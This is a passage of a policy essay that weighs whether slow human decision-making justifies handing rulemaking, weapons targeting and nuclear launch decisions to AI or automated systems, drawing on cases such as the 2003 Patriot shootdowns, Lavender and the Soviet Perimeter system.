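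One recent example began in July 2017, when an Air Canada jet almost landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting. Its cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, so it recorded over the approach during the plane's next flight. In October 2018 the NTSB, the accident investigator, recommended that recorders keep 25 hours. The FAA announced in March 2023 that it would write such a rule and published its proposal that December. The final rule, which covers newly built aircraft, was published on 2 February 2026, according to ARSA (2026), a trade group for aircraft repair stations.

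| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| From the recommendation to the FAA's announcement | 53 |
| From the announcement to the published proposal | 9 |
| Public comment | 2 |
| From the end of comments to the final rule | 24 |

The rule mainly replaces one number with another. The FAA also had to estimate costs and decide which aircraft to cover, but drafting the rule can't account for much of the 88 months. The longest wait came before the agency had publicly committed to a rule. The delay did some harm. In January 2024, during the comment period, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight, and investigators again lost the cockpit recording because the recorder had overwritten it.

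Faster drafting might have helped indirectly by letting the FAA start this rule sooner, since an agency with a fixed number of rule writers works through a queue. This is the best argument for drafting rules with AI, and the rule writers could use it as a tool while still making the decision themselves.

In another case, much of the text was already written when the agency started. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) reinstates, with additions, procedures that the department repealed in 2021. The department proposed the rule in May 2025, and it took effect about a year later, on 27 May 2026, according to AAAE's *Regulatory Alert*, a notice from an association of airport executives.

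Litigation over a rule can take longer than writing it. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation required airlines to show baggage and other fees more clearly. In January 2025 an appeals court found that the department had relied on data without giving airlines a chance to comment on it. Another round of comments might have taken two months. Crowell & Moring's *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments* (2026) reports that the court has since struck the rule down, and that the department restored the previous regulations in July 2026, two years after issuing the rule.

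### Decisions in a weekend

Governments can also decide quickly. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank used mainly by technology companies, announced on Wednesday 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. On Thursday its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Regulators closed the bank that morning. By Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had promised depositors access to all their money on Monday, including amounts above the $250,000 insurance limit. The Federal Reserve also offered loans to other banks to keep the panic from spreading.

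Officials could do this in a weekend because Congress had done the slow work of passing a law long before. The 1991 law lets the government protect uninsured depositors when a bank's failure threatens the financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it, and the Treasury secretary must agree after consulting the president. About a dozen people had to approve the decision, and they had until Monday morning because the banks were closed for the weekend.

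The same institutions were much slower before and after that weekend. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors hadn't pushed the bank hard enough to fix its problems. Afterwards the FDIC had to recover about $16 billion, the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at this bank and another that failed that weekend. It decided which banks would pay through ordinary rulemaking, which took from May to November.

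Even a legislature can act quickly when its members agree on the aim. In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, a covid relief package of about $2 trillion, eight days after senators introduced it. The Act added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' computers were too old to calculate a percentage of each person's wages, so in this case machines were a cause of delay. The haste also led to mistakes, including about 1.1 million relief payments to people who had died.

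### A century of change in a decade

The case that people are too slow becomes much stronger if everything else speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research group Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI developers use more computing power, train models more efficiently and find better ways to use them after training. They estimate that the combined effect on the best models is like increasing the computing power used in training more than 30-fold every year. Once AI contributes about as much to research as people do, total research effort will grow far faster than it does now.

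MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a version in which technology advances at its usual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the normal pace, the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force would contain about 33 years of technological change.

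In this scenario people become the bottleneck because the other steps have got faster, as with the manager who signs off security fixes. A law is also less useful if the technology it covers is obsolete by the time it passes. Some official timetables already cause problems at today's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in 2020 the US medicines regulator held its main advisory meeting on Pfizer's covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice. The regulator also had to examine the data in that time, but Britain authorised the same vaccine nine days before the United States did.

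MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some important decisions will have to be made before people have a superintelligent AI they can trust to help, and that agreements to share power must be made before anyone has gained too much of it. They conclude that people should start designing new institutions now and give officials better AI tools, not that they should hand government over to machines. They expect human thought and institutional timetables to limit how quickly governments can make good decisions, even with superintelligent advisers. Someone who accepts the speed argument could reply that this limit is the reason to remove people from the decisions. But that reply also depends on the fourth premise, that the machine's errors do less harm than the delay, and these decisions are hard to reverse.

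Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting those products into wide use. They argue that the last step takes decades because organisations have to change how they work, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors. If AI spreads in the same way, legislators will have years to see what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

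AI's abilities have grown fast. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that the leading model's score on a test of doctoral-level science questions rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026, while human experts score about 65%. The effects outside the laboratory have been more uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits well with Demirer and colleagues' finding that AI increased code far more than finished releases, but it fits badly with attacks on software. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to trust a diagnostic program, but a criminal doesn't need anyone's approval to use a new hacking tool. Legislators probably have more time to write good rules for hospitals than for hacking.

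People have complained about slow law since at least 1922, when the sociologist William Ogburn called the problem "cultural lag". One of his examples was factory machinery, which was injuring many American workers by about 1870, although most states passed no workers' compensation laws until after 1910. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in which a technology is easy to control when it is new and nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to change by the time they know. A faster legislature could act sooner once the harm was clear, but it would be no better at predicting the harm.

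The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* that talk of law "keeping up" treats several different problems as one. Sometimes a new activity needs a new rule, sometimes nobody is sure how an old rule applies, and sometimes an old rule covers the wrong things or no longer has a purpose. Many old rules apply to new technology without trouble. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, so Congress doesn't need to pass a new law for every new model. This supports Amodei's view that a fast technology may raise only a few issues for Congress.

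### Three governments that turned to AI

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to speed up rule-writing by using Gemini, Google's AI model, to draft rules. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told staff that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review 30 days after someone had the idea. "We want good enough," he said. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gemini produced a document resembling a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing.

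People would still check the draft, conduct the White House review, answer comments and issue the final rule. By January the department had used AI to draft one FAA rule, which was still unpublished, so there was no evidence yet that the plan sped up the whole process. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers. With fewer experts checking more drafts, their review could easily become nominal.

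The law allows agencies to use AI in this way, but they remain responsible for the reasoning. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog explains that a final rule must be the product of reasoned judgment, supported by evidence and responsive to significant comments. Another post on the same blog notes that explaining a decision in writing can take a long time. It describes a 2025 proposal by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026, which would save "93% of Man Hours". No cut on that scale had happened by then. Tech Policy Press discusses a court ruling against DOGE, which had rubber-stamped a language model's output when making funding decisions.

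AI may save more time when agencies read comments than during the comment period itself. The recorder rule was published two years after comments closed. Cary Coglianese, a professor who studies regulation, says in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that agencies already use AI to analyse the thousands of comments that some proposals attract. However, an AI summary could leave out the one comment that identifies a serious mistake.

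In 2025 the United Arab Emirates cabinet approved an AI system that is meant to cut the time for researching, drafting, evaluating and enacting laws by up to 70%, according to Telecom Review. The system would connect laws with court judgments and public services, look for gaps and propose drafts for specialists to review. In November 2026 the government was still developing it and hoped to make it available the following year, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), so the 70% is a target and nobody has yet measured a result.

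The UAE had already changed its laws quickly without the system. By January 2026 the government had updated 90% of federal legislation, according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The federal assembly only advises on laws, which leaves far fewer people able to delay one than in Brussels. A government white paper gives clear and coherent law priority over "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*.

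In September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a system of 32 AI assistants that will analyse policies and make recommendations to ministers, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026). But a federal decree-law forbids AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities and requires human review of AI-generated decisions, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

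Albania went furthest toward removing people from decisions, at least in appearance. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI avatar, as a minister responsible for overseeing public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the EU's security research institute. The government's main aim was to reduce corruption. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that almost a year later the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging other tenders.

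In a later speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building its new procurement system. The clearest saving he described was that bidders would no longer have to gather their own documents, because Diella would collect a company's records from more than 40 public registers. The agency's introduction to the speech says people will still make the decisions. According to Charter 97 (2026), a German think tank had already credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, but that is hard to reconcile with Rama's statement that work on the system was only about to start.

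### What consultation is worth

Some delay exists because governments have to listen to people before deciding. Nicholas Bagley, an American law professor, argues in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that imposing more procedures on agencies does little to make them legitimate and often helps well-organised groups that can afford lawyers and benefit when nothing changes. The comments an agency receives may also be a poor guide to public opinion. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. While an agency sorts through such comments, the harm the rule was meant to prevent continues.

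Others argue that people accept a result partly because of the procedure that produced it. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more willing to accept decisions that went against them, and part of what they meant by fairness was having a chance to state their case. Legislatures differ from courts, but they also need cooperation from people who lost the vote.

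Al Bayan reports that Maryam Al Hammadi, the UAE cabinet's secretary-general, used the example of an AI agent that processes and issues trade licences. The applicant gets an answer sooner, but she said the government must also treat the applicant fairly, make clear who is responsible and allow objections to a wrong or biased decision.

Consultation often accounts for only a small part of the delay. The cockpit-recorder rule took 88 months, and the public could comment for 2 of them. The recent proposals in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* allow 30 to about 60 days for comments. Answering comments takes longer, but the public had no formal chance to comment on a proposal during the 53 months before the FAA announced the rule. The European Parliament's committees spent seven months arguing over who would lead the AI Act, which didn't make the law any more legitimate. Governments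 could cut delays like these without taking away anyone's say.

Faster drafting could weaken consultation even if the comment period stayed the same. Suppose AI lets an agency publish ten proposals in the time it used to need for one, with 60 days to comment on each. A small airline with one lawyer would have about a tenth as much time to study each proposal. Zerzan described the Transportation Department's plan as "flooding the zone". AI could help the airline find the clauses that affect it. But if AI also wrote the airline's comments and summarised them for the agency, officials might learn little about what the airline's managers thought.

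Even a perfect drafting machine would not remove all the delay in lawmaking. Suppose a model could predict in April 2021 exactly which AI Act the EU would eventually agree on. Adopting that text at once would save about three years, but governments that disliked parts of it could fairly ask who had decided. Parliament and the Council could make the decision themselves by voting for the predicted text. The vote would take a day, but they would want time to read the text and argue about it first.

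## Are machines reliable enough? Weapons and nuclear command

The speed argument's fourth premise, that the machine's errors do less harm than the delay, is hardest to defend for weapons, because nobody can undo a wrong shot. The argument's strength depends largely on which decision the machine takes over. A crew defending a ship against a missile may have seconds. Officers choosing buildings to bomb often have hours or days. A president who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way may have about ten minutes, though a country can arrange its forces so that the president has much longer.

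### Guns that fire by themselves

For decades, machines have shot at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for stopping missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15*, a fact sheet on the gun, says the Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at a missile, then checks whether the missile has been destroyed. It evaluates an object using simple measurements, such as the object's speed and whether it is heading for the ship.

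The Phalanx gun is effective only to about a mile. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, and one flying three times as fast covers them in less than two. CNN reported that in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. The US Army uses a land version against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX.

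Larger warships also have Aegis, a system of radars, computers and missiles with an automatic mode of its own. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, explains that crews set the system's limits before they deploy, and would choose different ones for the crowded Persian Gulf than for the open Pacific. Crews watch the system but know they may be too slow to interrupt an attack, so they work hard on the settings beforehand. The essay calls this "human-starts-the-loop". The settings are an example of an *advance rule*, an instruction that people settle beforehand and a machine carries out when its conditions are met. The essay strongly favours autonomous weapons but would keep a human in the loop for drone strikes like those of its time, because the operators have minutes or hours to decide.

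These guns sometimes fire at the wrong target. During the Gulf War in 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, metal-coated strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. A few rounds hit the Missouri but hurt nobody. The fourth premise is still easy to accept here. A missile that gets through can kill dozens of sailors, while the gun's short range limits the harm from a false alarm, and friendly aircraft rarely fly straight at a warship at high speed.

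### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missiles reach much further than the Phalanx, into airspace where friendly aircraft are common. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile was much less likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to trust it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

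On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment without warning the Tornado's crew. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen.

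The inquiry found that several faults contributed to the shootdown. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, when they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The battery lacked one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

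A person made the final decision to fire on the Tornado, so keeping a human in the loop wasn't enough to prevent the mistake. The Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous against a real missile, but here the crew's speed made the machine's error fatal.

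Commanders responded by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that somebody could check the target again before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare to fire, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile with its own radar, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

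Patriot did well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight were clearly intercepted and the ninth probably was. None caused damage or deaths.

Patriot's error rate depends on whether one divides its mistakes by friendly flights or by its own engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. Those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very small chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile produced a large share of wrong shots. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would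 have been about 0.2% of engagements, even though Patriot would have been no better at recognising aircraft. The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, and recommended giving operators more control.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force tightened control by forbidding Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Both sides of the expected-loss comparison, the machine's error rate and the harm from waiting, depended on what was in the sky, but the automatic mode could mostly only be switched on or off as a whole. Hawley still thinks near-autonomous operation is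 necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

Identifying friendly aircraft is still difficult. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Janes reports that the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" on the cruiser and cohesion in the carrier group. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but nobody gave a cease-fire order for almost five minutes. People were too slow to stop the engagement, so a machine that suspended firing whenever a target might be friendly could be more useful than one that fired sooner.

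### Choosing whom to attack

In an attack, officers decide which people, vehicles and buildings to strike, and AI can now suggest targets faster than they can examine them. Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that keeping people in charge of each decision will fail in a war between well-equipped armies. Sensors, drones and networks will produce a stream of decisions that officers can't slow down. Asking colleagues for help won't work if the colleagues are overwhelmed too, and giving up goes against military culture. Hill and Gerras therefore expect officers to improvise in three ways:

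- They will bundle decisions, for example by approving a package of strikes without knowing what each one involves.
- They will defer to the machine and skip the checks that procedure requires.
- They will alter its settings without permission, perhaps by asking for less information about each target or letting the AI handle more cases alone.

Each shortcut clears the queue but leaves the person with less control than the organisation believes. Changing a setting can also disrupt other parts of the system that depend on it. The standby arrangement in 2003 was an improvised change that went wrong, although commanders made it to add a check. Hill and Gerras reluctantly conclude that AI systems that make lethal decisions without people are probably inevitable.

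Hill and Gerras take their evidence for deference from Lavender, an Israeli system that +972 Magazine described in April 2024 after interviewing six intelligence officers. The magazine reported that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One user, whom Hill and Gerras quote, reported spending 20 seconds on each target, approving dozens a day and having "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. Officers told the magazine that they used the time mainly to confirm that the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

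If the officers' account is right, these approvals were nominal review, and removing the officers would have saved 20 seconds per target without making the choices any better. But the army could have given them more than 20 seconds. According to +972, it often bombed the men it had marked in their homes at night, and a name on such a list usually stays useful for longer than a minute. One hundred officers working eight hours a day could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about 23 days. Some militants would have moved or carried out attacks in the meantime. But commanders chose how many strikes to order and how many people would check them, and some officers said their superiors kept pressing them for more targets.

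An error rate of 10% would also mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. That is a weak basis for the fourth premise, especially because a strike on a home can kill the rest of the family.

Hill and Gerras are mainly concerned with future wars, where some deadlines will be much shorter. A mobile rocket launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so a half-hour review would finish too late. A bridge or an ammunition depot will still be there tomorrow. A fast war contains both kinds of target, and the need to strike launchers quickly doesn't justify striking depots just as quickly.

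Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. She notes that people should sometimes stay out of the way, as Navy pilots do when they keep their hands off the F/A-18's control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the computer holds the right angle more reliably than they do. But she doesn't conclude that people should leave targeting. She argues that armed forces can reduce overreliance on machines through testing, training and doctrine, which they control more than most employers do.

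### Amodei's objection and the American rules

Dario Amodei addressed the fourth premise in February 2026, writing that the most advanced AI models were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that, without proper oversight, nobody could rely on them for the critical judgement that professional troops exercise. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael answered by calling Amodei a liar who wanted to control the US military personally. The Pentagon said it had no intention of removing people from weapons-targeting decisions, but it demanded permission for every lawful use.

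That reply doesn't dispute the claim about reliability, which Michael largely agreed with where civilians were at risk. Amodei's claim is about general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to the Phalanx, which performs one narrow task without a language model. A better model could also make the claim out of date.

American policy doesn't require a human in the loop for every weapon. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further input once someone has activated it. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows for judgement exercised beforehand. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field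 them. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from this approval, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden or very large attacks, when operators have the least time to respond and the target is usually a missile.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which makes any promise about them harder to interpret. Meanwhile, the armed forces are preparing to use more of them. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is still working out the details of a new command that Pete Hegseth proposed two months earlier.

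### Would machines fight better than soldiers?

The strongest defence of autonomous weapons compares them with real soldiers, who are often frightened, angry or exhausted. Heller, a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. He cites an experiment in which the order of the evidence affected naval air-defence officers' judgement, and they favoured information that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers did no better than trainees. Heller thinks machines will eventually obey the laws of war better than people do.

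One of his examples is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, about seven minutes after take-off. All 290 people on board died. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. If they had made better use of the system's information, they might not have shot it down.

Heller doesn't think supervising the machine solves the problem. Operators trust a reliable system too much, but warnings about its mistakes can make them trust it too little. Nobody can watch a screen intently for hours, and switching suddenly from boredom to a hard decision invites errors. He predicts that war between machines will soon be too fast for any human control. He wants "meaningful human certification" to replace control during the battle. People would decide beforehand what a weapon may attack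 and whether it can do so at least as well as soldiers, when they have time to think and aren't under fire.

This is a better argument than one from speed alone, because it moves the human decision to a calmer moment. But people also make mistakes when they are calm. The criteria that led the Patriot system to classify the Tornado as a missile were set long before the battle. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases among others, traces part of the risk to choices that officials and contractors made while developing the software. An error made at that stage is present in every copy of the weapon.

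Schwarz and Renic, who study the ethics of war, reply that Heller compares flawed people with an ideal machine. Heller cites a company's figure of 94.78% to show how well computers recognise objects. For weapons, he cites a claim of nearly 95% from a promotional video. The product in the video looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping centres and hotels. Battlefields have smoke, camouflage and enemies who try to deceive the sensors, and a system can fail when conditions differ only slightly from its training data.

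Even a machine that is 95% accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 are carrying guns, and a machine correctly classifies 95% of the armed people and 95% of the unarmed. It flags 95 armed people and 495 unarmed ones, so about 84% of the people it flags have no gun. Patriot faced the same problem with friendly aircraft over Iraq.

Schwarz and Renic also object to what they call a "fetishization of speed". They cite an account of Maven, an American targeting system, in which a person signs off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. In their view, setting the criteria beforehand isn't the same moral decision as choosing to kill a particular person, because nobody can know exactly whom the weapon will attack. A more accurate machine wouldn't answer that objection, though it would answer their doubts about whether autonomous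 weapons will make war less brutal, which they consider an open question. Heller thinks the most serious danger is that governments may find it easier to start wars if machines reduce casualties among soldiers and civilians.

### Launch on warning

The United States keeps about 400 nuclear missiles in underground silos. Russia knows where the silos are, and an attack could destroy most of the missiles before they are launched. *Launch on warning* means firing them after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive.

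A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. Satellites detect the heat of a launch within about a minute, and radars pick up the missiles later. Officers then have to judge whether the warning is real, reach the president and explain the options. Sending the order and launching US missiles takes several more minutes. By most estimates, this leaves the president ten minutes or less to decide, and nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

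Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters and other command posts showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and decided within about six minutes that there was no attack. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

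The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on 26 September 1983. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, tells the story in *Army of None*. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Just after midnight, a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported that the alarm was false. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of missiles. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the world came to war.

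A machine that required satellites and radars to agree would probably have rejected both alarms. Petrov's first reason would have been harder to program, because a programmer would have had to foresee the question of what an enemy would be trying to achieve with five missiles. There have also been too few alarms to measure how reliable an automatic system would be, and nobody can run a realistic test of a full nuclear war.

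Even very small error rates matter when a mistake could start a nuclear war. If an automatic system had a one in 10,000 chance each year of mistakenly starting a war that would kill 100 million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives a year. Speed also has a different benefit here than in missile defence. An interceptor can save the city that a missile is heading for, but retaliation can't. A fast launch saves the silo missiles from destruction, and its main purpose is to persuade an enemy beforehand that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile.

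### An American "dead hand"

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed automating the response to a nuclear attack in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave the president too little time to make a decision and send an order. Their proposed AI system would detect an attack, select a response that leaders had decided on in advance and direct the nuclear forces to carry it out. A guaranteed response would remove any temptation for an enemy to strike in the hope of killing the president before an order went out.

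The usual reply is that the United States already has forces that don't need to be launched in ten minutes. It has 14 submarines with nuclear missiles, and the several that are hidden at sea at any time would survive an attack on the silos. They could retaliate hours or days later, after people had confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and established who was responsible. The short deadline comes from wanting to use the silo missiles before they are destroyed, so a president who accepts losing them can wait.

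Submarines don't entirely remove the problem, because their crews still need an order, and Lowther and McGiffin are right to worry that an attack might kill the president or cut communications. The problem is keeping some lawful decision-maker alive and able to communicate, and successors, airborne command posts and backup radio links can help with that. A faster decision is another possible remedy, but it has the worst consequences if the warning is false.

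Perimeter, the Soviet system the proposal was named after, was more cautious than its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests. According to the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the leaders were out of contact, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the remaining missiles. The system required actual explosions, not just a warning, and left the decision to launch to people. It may have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who expected retaliation to happen without them had less reason to act on an uncertain alarm.

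Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea of an automatic American system soon after the proposal appeared. The US government's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control that decision, and the defence official who spoke about the Anthropic dispute in 2026 said no change was under consideration. These promises rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they do less to prevent a situation in which a president has a few minutes to respond to a computer's assessment and no time to question it. Even the decision to use nuclear weapons could then be the president's in name only.

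### Machines reacting to machines

An automatic weapon may work as its owner intended and still start a larger conflict, because the enemy's machines react to it. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe a wargame they ran about a future crisis in East Asia. The players represented countries including the United States, China and Japan, and had many autonomous weapons. Some put their weapons into autonomous mode to show resolve. When North Korea unexpectedly launched a missile, American and Japanese autonomous systems responded with force, and the crisis escalated in a way the players hadn't intended.

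Wong and colleagues concluded that machine speed could cause inadvertent escalation, and that machines might be poor at recognising when an opponent was trying to calm things down. Their evidence comes from one exploratory game, whose designers had to imagine what the weapons could do. It offers a plausible account of how this could happen, but little indication of how often. People escalate crises too, and the designers didn't run the same crisis with people making every decision for comparison.

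Scharre calls the extreme case a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices. Suppose a patrol drone misreads a warning shot as an attack and fires back. The other side's drones respond, and both sides' defences treat the exchange as the start of an offensive. Each step may follow the rules its programmers wrote, but the two countries have never tested their rules against each other. They can't easily do so, because each keeps its rules secret to stop the other from exploiting them. Stock exchanges can halt trading after a crash and cancel some of the trades, but no equivalent body can halt the fighting between two armies or cancel their strikes.

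## Do rivals force the pace? Financial markets

Share trading is a good test of the claim that rivals leave no choice but to automate, because trading firms have been replacing people with faster machines for decades. People on trading floors still handled most trades in the 1990s, and computers now handle nearly all of them. Investors gained because trading became cheaper, but most of that gain seems to have come before the late 2000s, and firms kept getting faster after that.

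### A trade on a stale price

A market maker is a firm that offers to both buy and sell the same security, and earns the gap between its two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker in New Jersey offers to buy shares in a fund at $99.99 and sell 1,000 of them at $100.01. The fund tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Traders in Chicago buy and sell futures, contracts whose value depends on the same index. The futures price jumps, so the fund's shares are now worth $100.05, but the market maker is still offering them at $100.01. Whoever buys the 1,000 shares before the market maker cancels the offer gains 4 cents a share, or $40.

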